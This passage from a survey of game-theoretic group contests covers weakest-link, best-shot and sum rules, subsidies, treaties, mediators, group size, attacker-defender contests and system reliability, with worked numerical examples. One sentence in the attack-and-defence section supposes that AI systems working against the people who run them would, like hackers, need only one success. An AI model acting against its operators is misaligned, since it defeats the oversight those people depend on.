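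Teammates could avoid this waste by telling each other their valuations and all making the effort that the least keen member prefers. If both groups do so, each group's effort rises from 2.5 to 4.3 on average. But the members are no better off, because each still makes an average effort of 4.3 and each group still wins half the time. Barbieri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for private costs. A group that shares information does better if its rival doesn't share, but if both share, the fiercer competition cancels the whole gain.

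Communication is more useful when the group has no rival. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the “Weakest Link”*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study people who contribute to a weakest-link public good and know only their own costs. One of their examples has two contributors. A level G of the good is worth G − G²/2 to each, and the probability that a person's cost per unit is below c is √c. Without communication, the average level of the good is 1/3 in the best equilibrium. If both reveal their costs and then contribute the amount that the one with the higher cost prefers, the average rises to 1/2.

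People who can report their exact costs have no reason to lie in this arrangement. Overstating their costs could only pull the good below the level they want, and understating them could only push it above that level. But honesty is not an equilibrium in another case Barbieri and Malueg consider, where countries, for reasons of secrecy, can reveal only whether their costs come from a generally favourable or unfavourable range.

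### Paying the weakest member

Giving the strongest member more reason to work does not help the group under the weakest-link rule. If a sponsor paid half of the strong member's costs in the group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30, the group's chance of winning would rise from a half to two thirds under the sum rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the subsidy would raise the effort the strong member is willing to make from 13.7 to 22.5, but his teammates would still stop at 7.5, so the group's chance of winning would not change.

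But the sponsor has to know who the weakest member is. When members know only their own costs, anyone might be the weakest. Barbieri and Malueg (2019) found in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods* that everyone benefits if even one member's costs are likely to be lower.

The strong member might also act as the sponsor. Lee found that in a contest between two groups of two, members with high valuations have an incentive to subsidise their partners, and that its strength depends on the gap between their valuations. Suppose the members of each pair value winning at 60 and 30, and a strong member offers to pay a share of his partner's costs. One more unit of effort from both partners raises the strong member's expected winnings by 2. His own unit costs him 1, and persuading his partner to match it costs him another 1, because the subsidy also applies to the 7.5 units his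 partner would have contributed anyway. A small subsidy therefore only breaks even, and a strong member gains from this kind of subsidy only if he values winning more than twice as much as his partner does. With two weak teammates to subsidise, he must value it more than three times as much as they do.

Suppose instead that the valuations are 120 and 30. If one strong member pays 75% of his partner's costs and the rival pair has no subsidy, his pair's effort rises from 7.5 to 19.2 and it wins four times in five. His payoff rises from 52.5 to 62.4, and his partner's from 7.5 to 19.2. But the other strong member has the same incentive. When each chooses his best subsidy given the other's, both pay half their partners' costs, all four people make an effort of 15, and each pair again wins half the time. The strong members' payoffs fall to 37.5 and their partners' return to 7.5.

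Countries can also help each other in kind, for example by building part of a poorer neighbour's dyke. In 2002, Vicary and Sandler compared such gifts with gifts of money. Their model has no rival group, and each country divides its income between a weakest-link good and everything else. Under the sum rule, moving money between contributors typically leaves the total unchanged, because the giver cuts back by as much as the receiver adds. Under the weakest-link rule, extra income can raise the level that the poorer country wants, and both countries may gain.

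Suppose a rich country has an income of 100 and a poor one has 40. Each unit of dyke height costs either country 1, and each country's welfare is the height of the lower dyke multiplied by the income that country has left. Each then prefers to spend half its income on its dyke, so without help the poor country stops at 20. The rich country does best to give it 6.7 before they build. The poor country spends half of the gift on its dyke and keeps the rest, and both dykes rise to 23.3.

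A gift of 6.7 units of dyke has the same effect as the equivalent gift of money if it comes before the poor country decides what to build, because the poor country then builds less for itself and keeps the saving. Gifts in kind are better when the giver can build more cheaply, and money is better when the receiver can.

The result changes if the rich country can keep adding to its neighbour's dyke while both are building. In the best equilibrium, the poor country cuts its own contribution from 20 to 12 and the rich country adds 16.

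| Arrangement | Height of both dykes | Income the rich country has left | Income the poor country has left | Welfare of the rich country | Welfare of the poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Gift of 6.7, made first | 23.3 | 70 | 23.3 | 1,633 | 544 |
| Help in kind while both build | 28 | 56 | 28 | 1,568 | 784 |

The dykes are highest with this open-ended help, but the rich country is worse off than if it could not have helped at all. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, explain that gifts in kind effectively turn the weakest-link rule into the sum rule. Once one country can fill the gap in another's defences, the country receiving help can free-ride. A rich country that wants to avoid this has to make its gift first and convince its neighbour that no more will follow.

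### Treaties

Caparrós and Finus leave gifts in kind aside and ask when a treaty can raise the lowest contribution. Their examples include rules against money laundering, and a minimum standard for AI safety could pose the same problem. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose the contribution level that maximises their combined payoff, while every other country chooses for itself. The lowest contribution sets everyone's protection. A treaty is stable if no signatory would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

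Identical countries don't need a treaty, because they want the same level of protection and reach it anyway. If countries differ, a treaty can raise protection only by including the country that wants the least, because that country's level otherwise limits everyone's. But a higher level makes that country worse off, so it leaves. No treaty that raises protection is therefore stable unless countries can pay each other. If they can, at least one such treaty is always stable, and every country gains from it.

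Payments can hold a treaty together only if the treaty's combined payoff is at least as large as the sum of what each signatory would get if it alone left. Suppose a country with a preferred level of b gets a payoff of bQ − q²/2, where q is its own level and Q is the lowest level that any country chooses. Three countries that sign a treaty then choose the average of their preferred levels. That average is 4 in every row of the table, so their combined payoff under the treaty is always 24.

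| Preferred levels | Level without a treaty | Combined gain from a treaty of all three | Sum of payoffs from leaving alone | Stable with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2 | 6 | 18 | Yes |
| 2, 5, 5 | 2 | 6 | 24.75 | No |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 1, 5.5, 5.5 | 1 | 13.5 | 25.7 | No |

When the preferred levels are 2, 2 and 8, the keen country has to pay the other two, because if it left the treaty, the level would fall back to 2. When they are 2, 5 and 5, each keen country would rather let the other pay. If one of them left, the other would still pay the reluctant country to go up to 3.5, so the one that left would lose little protection and save its share of the payments. A treaty between the reluctant country and one keen country is stable, so free-riding returns, with the other keen country avoiding the payments rather than the building.

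Caparrós and Finus found that treaties are most stable when the reluctant countries are all just below the average and a single country is far above it, but such treaties tend to achieve less. The gains are largest when one country would otherwise hold the rest far below the level they want, as in the last row of the table. The row with preferred levels of 2, 2 and 8 is an exception, and the paper's 2020 version describes the link between stability and small gains only as a tendency.

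These results assume that countries always reach the highest level at which none of them wants to cut back. In minimum-effort experiments, large groups often settle much lower, so Caparrós and Finus also consider countries that reach only a fraction of that level. If signing a treaty doesn't improve their coordination, countries that are alike fall short with or without one. If the signatories coordinate as though they were a single country, even countries that are alike benefit from a treaty, and the only stable one includes them all. The treaty then remedies low expectations without any payments between countries.

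### Private advice from a mediator

Arce and Sandler study a milder rule, which they call weaker-link. The smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones also count. In their main example, two countries each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The table gives one country's payoff after costs.

| Its own contribution | Other contributes 0 | Other contributes 1 | Other contributes 2 |
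|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

If both countries contributed 2 units, each would get a payoff of 4, but either could get 4.5 by cutting its contribution to 1. In the equilibria where neither country randomises, one contributes 1 unit and gets a payoff of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3.

A mediator can improve on this by giving each country private advice. The mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both countries contribute 2, the first contributes 2 and the second 1, or the first contributes 1 and the second 2. Each country hears only its own part. A country that hears "1" knows the other has heard "2", and contributing 1 is its best reply. A country that hears "2" can't tell whether the other will contribute 1 or 2, and it expects 3.25 if it obeys. Both countries therefore have reason to follow the advice,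 and each expects 3.67 on average, more than either gets in the equilibria without a mediator.

The secrecy is essential because a country that knew both had heard "2" would contribute 1. Arce and Sandler see this as a formal account of political leadership, in which a leader coordinates others by controlling what they know and may keep part of the gain as a reward.

Their example is very fragile, though. A country told to contribute 2 expects 3.25 whether it contributes 2, 1 or nothing, so it has no positive reason to obey. If each unit cost 2.01 instead of 2, no set of probabilities for these three plans would make the advice worth following. The countries in the example are also identical. When Arce and Sandler halve one country's costs, a mediator can make that country better off, but not the other.

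A mediator is less useful under the strict weakest-link rule. If the only problem is low expectations, publicly announcing the level to aim for is enough, provided that everyone believes the others will follow it. A mediator can't use secret advice to persuade a member to exceed the effort he prefers, because the member would be better off cutting back to that level whatever the others do. Arce and Sandler note that when costs are unequal, the member with the highest cost limits what the others match.

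## Rules between the extremes, and the effect of group size

Arce and Sandler's weaker-link rule is closer to most real groups than any of the three pure rules. Specialists on a research project can partly make up for a colleague's poor work, but they can't replace him completely. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2013), in *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, study contests between such groups using a formula with one adjustable parameter, γ. The version in their working paper *Technological Determinants of the Group-Size Paradox* (2011) is the easiest to follow. For a group of m members, the group's effort is

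X = m · [(x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₘ^γ)/m]^(1/γ)

This is a kind of average of the members' efforts, multiplied by the number of members, m. When γ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so X is the sum. Lower values of γ give more weight to small efforts, and as γ goes to minus infinity the average becomes the lowest effort. Values above 1 give more weight to large efforts, and as γ goes to infinity the average becomes the highest effort. When groups of the same size compete, m cancels out.

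Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula. The elasticity, 1/(1 − γ), measures how easily one member's effort can replace another's, and it stays the same however much effort each member makes. The table applies the formula to a group of two.

| γ | Rule | Group effort when members make 9 and 1 | Group effort when members make 9 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Best-shot | 18 | 18 |
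| 2 | Better-shot | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 1 | Sum | 10 | 9 |
| ½ | Weaker-link | 8 | 4.5 |
| Approaching 0 | Weaker-link | 6 | 0 |
| −1 | Weaker-link | 3.6 | 0 |
| Minus infinity | Weakest-link | 2 | 0 |

Rules with γ below 1 are weaker-link rules, and those with γ above 1 are better-shot rules. But for a group with an unreliable member, it matters more whether γ is above zero. If it is, the others can still achieve something when that member does nothing; otherwise, the whole group's effort counts as zero.

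Theorists also compare rules by their axioms, the basic requirements from which a formula follows. Münster (2009) gave axioms for the lottery contest between groups. In *A Review of Axioms for Group Contest Success Functions* (Hausken, 2022), the essential requirement for the sum rule is that one member's effort is sufficient. A rule that multiplies efforts, as this formula in effect does when γ approaches zero, requires everyone to contribute. Under the sum rule, moving a unit of effort from one member to another also leaves the group's chances of winning unchanged (Hausken, 2016). Someone choosing a rule for a real group can therefore ask what would happen if one member stopped contributing, and whether another could replace that effort unit for unit.

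### How members divide the work

In a lottery contest, a group that follows this formula behaves like a single player. Let Y be the rival group's effort and a be X/m, the group's average in the sense above. Extra effort by a member who is making an effort of x raises the group's effort at the rate (a/x)^(1−γ). If he values winning at v, he stops when

v · Y/(X + Y)² · (a/x)^(1−γ) = 1

Solving this for each member's effort and putting the results back into the formula gives V · Y = (X + Y)², where

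V = [(v₁^s + v₂^s + … + vₘ^s)/m]^(1/s), with s = γ/(1 − γ)

This is the condition for a single player who values winning at V. The group's effective valuation is therefore another kind of average, this time of its members' valuations, and a group with effective valuation V₁ has probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂) of beating one with V₂.

The next table shows the efforts that the group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30 makes against an identical group. The last column gives the group's chance of winning against three people who each value winning at 40.

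| γ | Strong member's effort | Each weak member's effort | Effective valuation | Chance against 40, 40, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| ½ | 7.5 | 1.9 | 40 | 50% |
| Approaching 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 37.8 | 49% |
| −1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 36.8 | 48% |
| Approaching minus infinity | 3 | 3 | 36 | 47% |

More complementarity (a lower γ) makes the members' efforts more equal but a mixed group less likely to win. The weak members do more, while the strong member cuts back by a larger amount. In a group whose members all value winning equally, γ has no effect. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel conclude that complementarity doesn't solve free-riding, contrary to what one might expect from Hirshleifer's account of the weakest-link rule.

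The last row is surprising because under the strict weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium for this group against its twin was an effort of 7.5 each. An effort of 3 was also an equilibrium, but a poor one. Under the strict rule, a member who cuts back from the common level lowers his group's effort by the full amount of the cut. If the rule is only very close to the minimum, he lowers it by a fraction of the cut, because the others' efforts still count a little. The three members' fractions add up to 1. In equilibrium the strong member's is one fifth and each weak member's is two fifths, so each acts as if winning were worth 12 to him (60 × 1/5 or 30 × 2/5). A single player who values winning at 12 makes an effort of 3 against an identical opponent.

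Hirshleifer's claim that people hardly free-ride under the weakest-link rule therefore holds when only the lowest effort counts and members expect the best equilibrium, but a little substitution between members can bring the free-riding back. Cornes and Hartley found something similar for public goods without a rival. As their formula approaches the weakest-link rule, its equilibrium approaches one of that rule's equilibria, but usually not the best one.

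A rule between the sum and the minimum removes many of the mediocre equilibria that the strict minimum allows, but not necessarily the worst, in which nobody makes any effort. In *Group size and group success in conflicts* (2020), Kolmar and Rommeswinkel note that when γ is zero or below, members may all do nothing because nobody can achieve anything alone. Their claim in the 2010 draft of *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, that there is only one equilibrium for every value of γ strictly between minus infinity and 1 other than zero, is therefore too strong. Bosco, Gilli and Sorrentino (2024) introduce uncertainty into weakest-link contests and find that, in one of their two settings, an equilibrium with no effort by anyone is robust to it.

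Better-shot rules typically have several equilibria, as Cornes and Hartley show for public goods. Here too, each member's share of the work depends on costs. *Optimal Group Contest* (Lee and Song, 2014) studies groups of two in which an effort of x costs an amount proportional to x^k. If costs rise with the square of effort, a member who values winning twice as much as the other makes twice the other's effort under the sum rule (γ = 1) and four times as much when γ is 1.5. The member who values winning less stops only when γ reaches 2. With a constant cost per unit of effort, he would already have stopped at 1. An idle teammate is therefore poor evidence about the rule unless one also knows what his effort would have cost.

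### Coordinating by talk

In *A tractable group all-pay auction*, Barbieri and Topolyan (2025) study all-pay auctions in which teammates coordinate through a random signal shared only within their group. Under mild conditions, they find a single equilibrium distribution of efforts across a wide range of complementarity. This distribution doesn't depend on which signal the teammates use, and costless talk before play can achieve the same result without a mediator.

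For example, suppose the group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30 faces an identical group and γ is ½. Each group draws a target for its effort, with every value from 0 to 40 equally likely. If the target is 40, the strong member makes an effort of 30 and each weak member makes 7.5. For lower targets, they all scale down in proportion. An extra unit from the strong member raises his group's effort by 2/3, and each unit of group effort adds 1/40 to the chance of winning. The extra unit is therefore worth 60 × 2/3 ÷ 40 = 1 to him, which equals its cost. An extra unit from a weak member raises the group's effort by 4/3 and is worth 30 × 4/3 ÷ 40 = 1 to that member, so no member of either group can gain by departing from the plan, whatever the target.

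This single distribution contrasts with the many equilibria under the strict weakest-link and best-shot rules. Under the best-shot rule, *Correlated play in weakest-link and best-shot group contests* reports that a shared signal leaves only one equilibrium, apart from which member does the work. Under the strict weakest-link rule, a signal doesn't rule out the old equilibria, because teammates can ignore it and stay at any common effort up to half the lowest valuation. Much of the multiplicity thus comes from assuming that a group's effort exactly equals its lowest member's effort and that teammates can't coordinate.

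Even so, the coordination is limited. In the example, all three members would be better off if their group always aimed for 40, since they would then beat a rival who kept drawing targets at random. The equilibrium holds because no member can gain by changing only his own effort, but it would not hold if the group could make a binding agreement.

### Whether another member helps

Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing the best amount of a collective good. The corresponding claim about contests, which Esteban and Ray call the group-size paradox, is that a larger group may be less successful than a smaller one. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel test for it by adding a member who cares as much about winning as the others do. The weak form of the paradox holds if the group's chance of winning then falls or stays the same, and the strict form holds only if it falls.

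In a lottery contest under the pure rules, with constant costs and members who do not randomise their efforts, the effect of adding a member depends on how much that member values winning.

| Rule | Newcomer cares as much as the keenest member | Newcomer cares less than anyone else | Newcomer cares more than anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No change | No change | Helps |
| Best-shot | No change if the keenest member does the work | Hurts only if he takes over the work | Helps if he does the work |
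| Weakest-link, best equilibrium | No change | Hurts | No change |

If a group doesn't know how much newcomers will care, growth has opposite effects under the two extreme rules. Suppose each member's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. In a group of three, the highest valuation averages 45 and the lowest 15. In a group of ten, the averages are 54.5 and 5.5. A larger group is more likely to include someone who cares a lot, which helps under the best-shot rule if that person does the work, and someone who hardly cares, which hurts under the weakest-link rule.

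Under the sum rule, larger groups have an advantage when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, because each member can do less and avoid the most expensive units. Suppose everyone values winning at 60 and an effort of x costs x²/15. A group of three then beats a group of two 55% of the time. This example assumes that every member of the winning group enjoys the full prize. If the winners divide it equally, each member of a larger group has less to gain, and larger groups have the advantage only if costs rise faster than the square of effort.

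In their 2020 article, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel trace the effect of size in groups of equally keen members to two properties of the rule. The first is returns to scale, or whether doubling everyone's effort doubles the group's. The second is social-interactions effects, which they called group-size bias in the 2011 version and defined there by whether the same total effort counts for more when more people share it. For example, 100,000 people demonstrating for one hour put in as many hours as 10,000 demonstrating for ten, but the larger crowd may attract more press coverage and so have more influence on politicians.

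The formula at the start of this section has no such bias. If everyone values winning at 60, a group of three and a group of two each win half the time for any γ below 1, apart from the equilibria where members do nothing. The 2010 draft of the 2013 paper uses a formula without the two adjustments for m:

X = (x₁^γ + x₂^γ + … + xₘ^γ)^(1/γ)

Here, if each member makes an effort of 1 and γ is ½, two members produce 4 and three produce 9. If γ is −1, two produce ½ and three produce only ⅓. In equilibrium, the group of three wins 60% of the time when γ is ½ and 31% when γ is −1. The larger group almost always wins when γ is just above zero and almost always loses when it is just below. This sudden reversal comes from the formula and is no guide to how real groups behave.

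As this formula approaches the minimum, the draft's equation gives the group of three a 40% chance of winning, because responsibility for each extra unit is split among more people. This contradicts the draft's statement that size stops mattering in that limit. Under the strict weakest-link rule, size has no effect in the best equilibrium, where everyone in both groups makes an effort of 15.

When members value winning differently, a newcomer helps under the size-neutral formula if he values winning at more than the group's effective valuation. For the group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30, this threshold is 40 when γ is ½ and 36.8 when γ is −1. Someone who values winning at 38 would therefore weaken the group when γ is ½ but strengthen it when γ is −1. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel prove that the threshold always falls as complementarity rises. The formula counts all group members, including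 inactive ones. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel defend this in the 2020 article by arguing that a campaign by 100 people may carry less weight if the policy affects 1,000 people than if it affects only those 100.

### Putting strong and weak members together

In *Optimal sorting in group contests with complementarities*, Brookins, Lightle and Ryvkin (2015) ask how a manager should divide people between two competing teams so that the teams together produce the most. They find that when effort costs rise moderately steeply, balanced teams are best if complementarity is weak, and teams as unequal as possible are best if it is strong.

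The pure rules show why, even with constant costs. Suppose two people value winning at 60 and two at 30, and the manager puts them in pairs. Under the sum rule, each mixed pair makes a group effort of 15, for a total of 30. If he instead pairs the strong members together and the weak members together, the total falls to 20. Under the weakest-link rule, the weaker member of each mixed pair limits the group's effort to at most 7.5, for a total of 15. Sorting the members by strength raises this total to 20, because the strong pair can then make an effort of 13.3, while the weak pair makes 6.7.

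## Attackers who need one success against defenders who need them all

In every contest so far, both groups followed the same rule, but in an attack, the attackers often follow the best-shot rule and the defenders the weakest-link rule. A burglar needs only one unlocked door, however well the householder locked the others. After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA told the British government, "We only have to be lucky once." Hackers also need only one success, and the same might be true of AI systems if they worked against the people who run them.

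Chowdhury and Topolyan, in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (2016), analyse contests in which the attacking group needs only one success and the defending group must stop every attack. In their leading example, the attackers are antitrust authorities. Firms in several countries fix prices and hide the evidence, and any one country's authority can expose the whole cartel by catching its most careless member. Security agencies can be on either side. When they hunt a terrorist network, one agency's success is enough, but when the terrorists strike, the agencies have to stop every attempt.

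### A careless defender and a careless attacker

Suppose the attackers follow the best-shot rule, the defenders follow the weakest-link rule, and the two sides compete in a lottery contest. As before, only one attacker makes any effort, and all the defenders make the same effort.

Let the active attacker value winning at A and make an effort of x, and let each defender make an effort of y. The attacker can choose his side's effort freely, so he stops when

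A · y/(x + y)² = 1, which gives x = √(Ay) − y

A defender can't raise his side's effort alone, so it is enough that he doesn't want to cut it. If the least keen defender values winning at D, this requires

D · x/(x + y)² ≥ 1

Combining the two conditions gives Dx ≥ Ay, and substituting for x gives

y ≤ AD²/(A + D)²

Every common effort above zero and up to this ceiling is an equilibrium, but only the ceiling is coalition-proof. At the ceiling, the active attacker's effort is A²D/(A + D)² and the defence wins with probability D/(A + D), as if the active attacker and the least keen defender were the only contestants. If several attackers are equally keen, any one of them may be the active one.

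When everyone values winning at 60, each defender and the active attacker make an effort of 15, and the defence wins half the time. If one defender values winning at only 15, the ceiling on the defenders' effort falls to 60 × 15²/75² = 2.4. Every defender then makes an effort of 2.4, the attacker makes 9.6, and the defence wins 20% of the time. The other defenders would each like to make an effort of 14.4, but anything above 2.4 would be wasted. An attacker who values winning at only 15 doesn't weaken his side, because another attacker who values winning more makes the effort.

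Larger groups therefore favour the attack if members' valuations vary. Suppose each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. If the keenest attacker faced the least keen defender, and each had the average valuation for that role, the defence would have a 25% chance of winning with three people on each side and a 9% chance with ten.

Low expectations among the defenders also do more harm here than in a contest between two weakest-link groups, where both groups could be better off making little effort. If everyone values winning at 60 but the defenders expect each other to make an effort of only 5, the active attacker makes an effort of 12.3 and the defence wins 29% of the time. Each defender's payoff falls from 15 to 12.3, while the active attacker's rises from 15 to 30.4. The attackers can't get stuck at a low effort like this, since any one of them can raise the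 group's effort alone.

Chowdhury and Topolyan also consider cases in which one side's efforts add up. In a search, for example, agencies with separate territories may each contribute something the others can't. The table gives the defence's chance of winning in the coalition-proof outcome when each attacker values winning at 60.

| Attackers' rule | Defenders' rule | All defenders value winning at 60 | One defender values winning at 15 |
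|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | Weakest-link | 50% | 20% |
| Sum | Weakest-link | 50% | 20% |
| Best-shot | Sum | 50% | 50% |

If the strength of the defence depends on the sum of the defenders' efforts, a lax defender makes no difference, because the keen ones would do the work anyway. The range of equilibria with lower defensive effort disappears too.

As in contests where both sides follow the best-shot rule, the strongest attacker may leave the effort to a weaker one. Chowdhury and Topolyan give a condition for this in the coalition-proof outcome, but it is mistaken. Suppose the attackers value winning at 60, 30 and 30 and every defender values it at 30. Their condition requires the active attacker to value winning at 40 or more, which rules out the two weak ones. But they calculate the strong attacker's gain from stepping in as though the defenders would adjust their efforts at once,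 whereas in a Nash equilibrium the defenders' effort stays at 7.5. The strong attacker then faces the same choice as in the earlier best-shot example, where he did better to stay idle, so a weak attacker can be the active one. The defence then wins half the time, compared with a third if the strong attacker is active.

When the higher effort always wins, nobody can settle on a fixed effort. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *Best-shot Versus Weakest-link in Political Lobbying*, find equilibria of this contest in which every attacker is active and the defenders, choosing at random, fail to match each other's efforts. If two attackers face two defenders and all four value winning at 60, there is an equilibrium in which all four choose efforts between 0 and 20 with the same probabilities. The defence wins only if both defenders choose higher efforts than both attackers. The chance of this is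 one in six, because there are six equally likely ways to divide the four into a higher and a lower pair. With three on each side, the chance is one in twenty. Each defender's expected payoff is zero in both cases, and each attacker's is 40 with two on each side.

### One defender with many fronts

A defender who guards every front himself doesn't depend on teammates, but his position may still be hopeless. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study one attacker and one defender who meet on several fronts at once. The attacker needs to win on only one front, while the defender needs to win on all of them. Each front is a separate lottery contest with its own random draw.

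Let n be the number of fronts and p the chance that the defender holds any one of them. Extra effort on one front makes a difference only if all the others hold, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹. If both sides fight on every front, the conditions on each are

D · pⁿ⁻¹ · x/(x + y)² = 1 and A · pⁿ⁻¹ · y/(x + y)² = 1

Efforts are therefore proportional to valuations, as in a single contest, and p = D/(A + D). But the defender survives only with probability pⁿ, and he has to mount n defences. His expected payoff is positive only if D is more than n − 1 times A. Below that threshold he sometimes makes no effort anywhere. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives the full solution and proves that it is the only equilibrium. The table shows the solution for an attacker and a defender who both value winning at 60.

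| Fronts | Chance that the defender surrenders | Defender's effort per front if he fights | Attacker's effort per front | Chance that every front holds | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 25% | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 50% | 5.9 | 3.0 | 15% | 0 | 42 |
| 5 | 75% | 3.9 | 1.0 | 8% | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 89% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 4% | 0 | 55 |

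With three or more fronts, the defender can't always fight in equilibrium. If he did, the attacker would attack so hard that the defender would do better to surrender. If he never fought, the attacker would make so little effort that defence would become easy. The defender therefore surrenders just often enough to keep the attacker's effort at the level where the defender does equally well by fighting or surrendering.

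Clark and Konrad found that an advantage at every front only raises the number of fronts at which the defender's payoff reaches zero. If each unit of defensive effort counts for as much as ten units of attack, the defender fights as if he valued winning ten times as much. When both sides actually value winning equally, his payoff then reaches zero at 11 fronts instead of two.

Adding fronts is worse for the defence than adding members to a group of defenders who all value winning equally. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's contest, three defenders who each value winning at 60 win half the time, just as one would, because a single random draw decides the contest and its odds depend on the lowest effort. A defender with three fronts must win a separate draw on each front.

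### Independent links and backups

Even when nobody acts strategically, a system that needs every link to work can be much less reliable than any single link. If a system has 100 links that fail independently, and each works 99% of the time, all 100 work together only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the whole system to work 99% of the time, each link has to work 99.99% of the time.

When links are independent, their reliabilities multiply, so improving any link helps, even the best one. This differs slightly from the weakest-link rule, under which the lowest reliability alone would determine the system's, and the 100 links would make a system that worked 99% of the time. A bad link still does the most damage. If one of the 100 links works only half the time, the system works 18% of the time, and making that link as reliable as the others roughly doubles that figure.

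Backups can make the system much more reliable. If each of the 100 links has an independent backup that also works 99% of the time, a link and its backup both fail once in 10,000 times, and the system works 99% of the time instead of 37%. Building a second complete chain takes just as many parts, but the system then works only 60% of the time. Engineers call links that must all work a series system and links that can replace each other a parallel system. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) applies the distinction to systems of independent components under attack.

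Backups help less when one cause can disable both a link and its replacement. If half of each link's failures have such a cause, the system with 100 backups works about 60% of the time. A chain without backups works more often when its links share causes of failure, because links that fail together stop the chain less often than links that fail at different times. If all 100 links always failed at the same moment, the chain would work 99% of the time.

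### When the stronger force always wins

In Clark and Konrad's model, the attacker fights on every front even though he needs only one success, because each front gives him another chance to get lucky. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, remove the luck, so whoever commits more force to a target wins it. The attacker then strikes at most one target, which he picks at random, and varies the force he uses. Kovenock and Roberson call this strategy guerrilla warfare.

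An attacker gains nothing by striking more than one target if the defender puts the same amount at every target but varies that amount unpredictably. If the attacker strikes two targets with forces of 12 and 8, he succeeds only when the common level of defence is below 12, and then he didn't need the 8. In laboratory experiments, many attackers also concentrated on one target under the lottery formula, where in theory they should attack every target.

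When there are three targets and both sides value winning at 60, the attacker strikes one target with a force between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. The defender leaves all three undefended two thirds of the time. The rest of the time he defends each with a force drawn from the same range, and wins half the time. He therefore wins one time in six overall, close to the 15% in the lottery contest, and his expected payoff is again zero.

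Kovenock and Roberson also allow for targets with backups, where the attacker has to destroy every copy. They measure the defender's exposure by adding 1 for each target without a backup and 1/k for each group of k copies. The defender sometimes gives up if this total times the value the attacker places on winning is more than the value the defender places on it, and the attacker sometimes gives up if it is less. The table shows how backups affect a defender with three vital functions when both sides value winning at 60.

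| Copies of each function | Exposure | Chance of no defence | Chance of no attack | Chance that the defence holds | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 0 | 17% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 33% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 63% | 15 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 30 |

In equilibrium the defender guards at most one copy of each function, chosen at random, while an attacker who wants to knock out that function has to strike every copy. These payoffs leave out the cost of building the copies. The defender's payoff stays at zero until he has a fourth copy, so if he has to pay for them, he gains nothing from the second and third unless he also builds the fourth.

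Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, give the attacker a second weapon, meant to represent suicide attacks, which comes only in whole units but delivers more force for its cost. In the equilibrium they describe, the attacker still strikes at most one target and doesn't always use the new weapon. If there are three targets, the defender values winning at 360 and the attacker values it at 60, then with ordinary weapons only, the attacker strikes half the time and the defender's payoff is 180. If the attacker also has a weapon that costs 40 and delivers a force of 70, the most force he can get for 60 rises from 60 to 90. He then strikes three quarters of the time, and the defender's payoff falls to 90.

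### Many people looking after one system

A single owner can decide where to put guards and backups, but different people often look after different parts of a system. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, had in mind the programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running. His main model has no attacker who responds to what they do. The chance that the system works rises with their combined effort, but each additional unit of combined effort raises it by less. The combined effort may be the sum, the minimum or the maximum of their individual efforts.

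Suppose two people value a working system at 60 and 30, and effort costs each of them 1 per unit. If their combined effort is X, the system works with probability X/(X + 15), as in a lottery contest against a rival whose effort is fixed at 15.

| Rule | Efforts if each person chooses alone | Chance that the system works | Efforts that are best for the two together | Chance that the system works |
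|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 and 0 | 50% | 21.7 in total | 59% |
| Weakest-link | At most 6.2 each | 29% | 11.0 each | 42% |
| Best-shot | 15 and 0, or 0 and 6.2 | 50% or 29% | 21.7 by one person | 59% |

Varian found that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines reliability under the sum rule, while the person with the lowest ratio determines it under the weakest-link rule. Even with perfect cooperation, a weakest-link system should be less reliable than one under the sum rule, because each improvement requires more effort from everybody. He treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to the sum rule, but this overlooks an equilibrium in which the person who values the system at 30 makes an effort of 6.2 and the other does nothing. The other person gets 17.6 this way and would get only 15 by taking over.

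If people differ at random in how hard they find the work, a larger group does better under the sum rule and worse under the weakest-link rule, as in group contests. A firm would therefore want many testers if their efforts add up, but only a few careful programmers if any one of them can introduce a fatal error.

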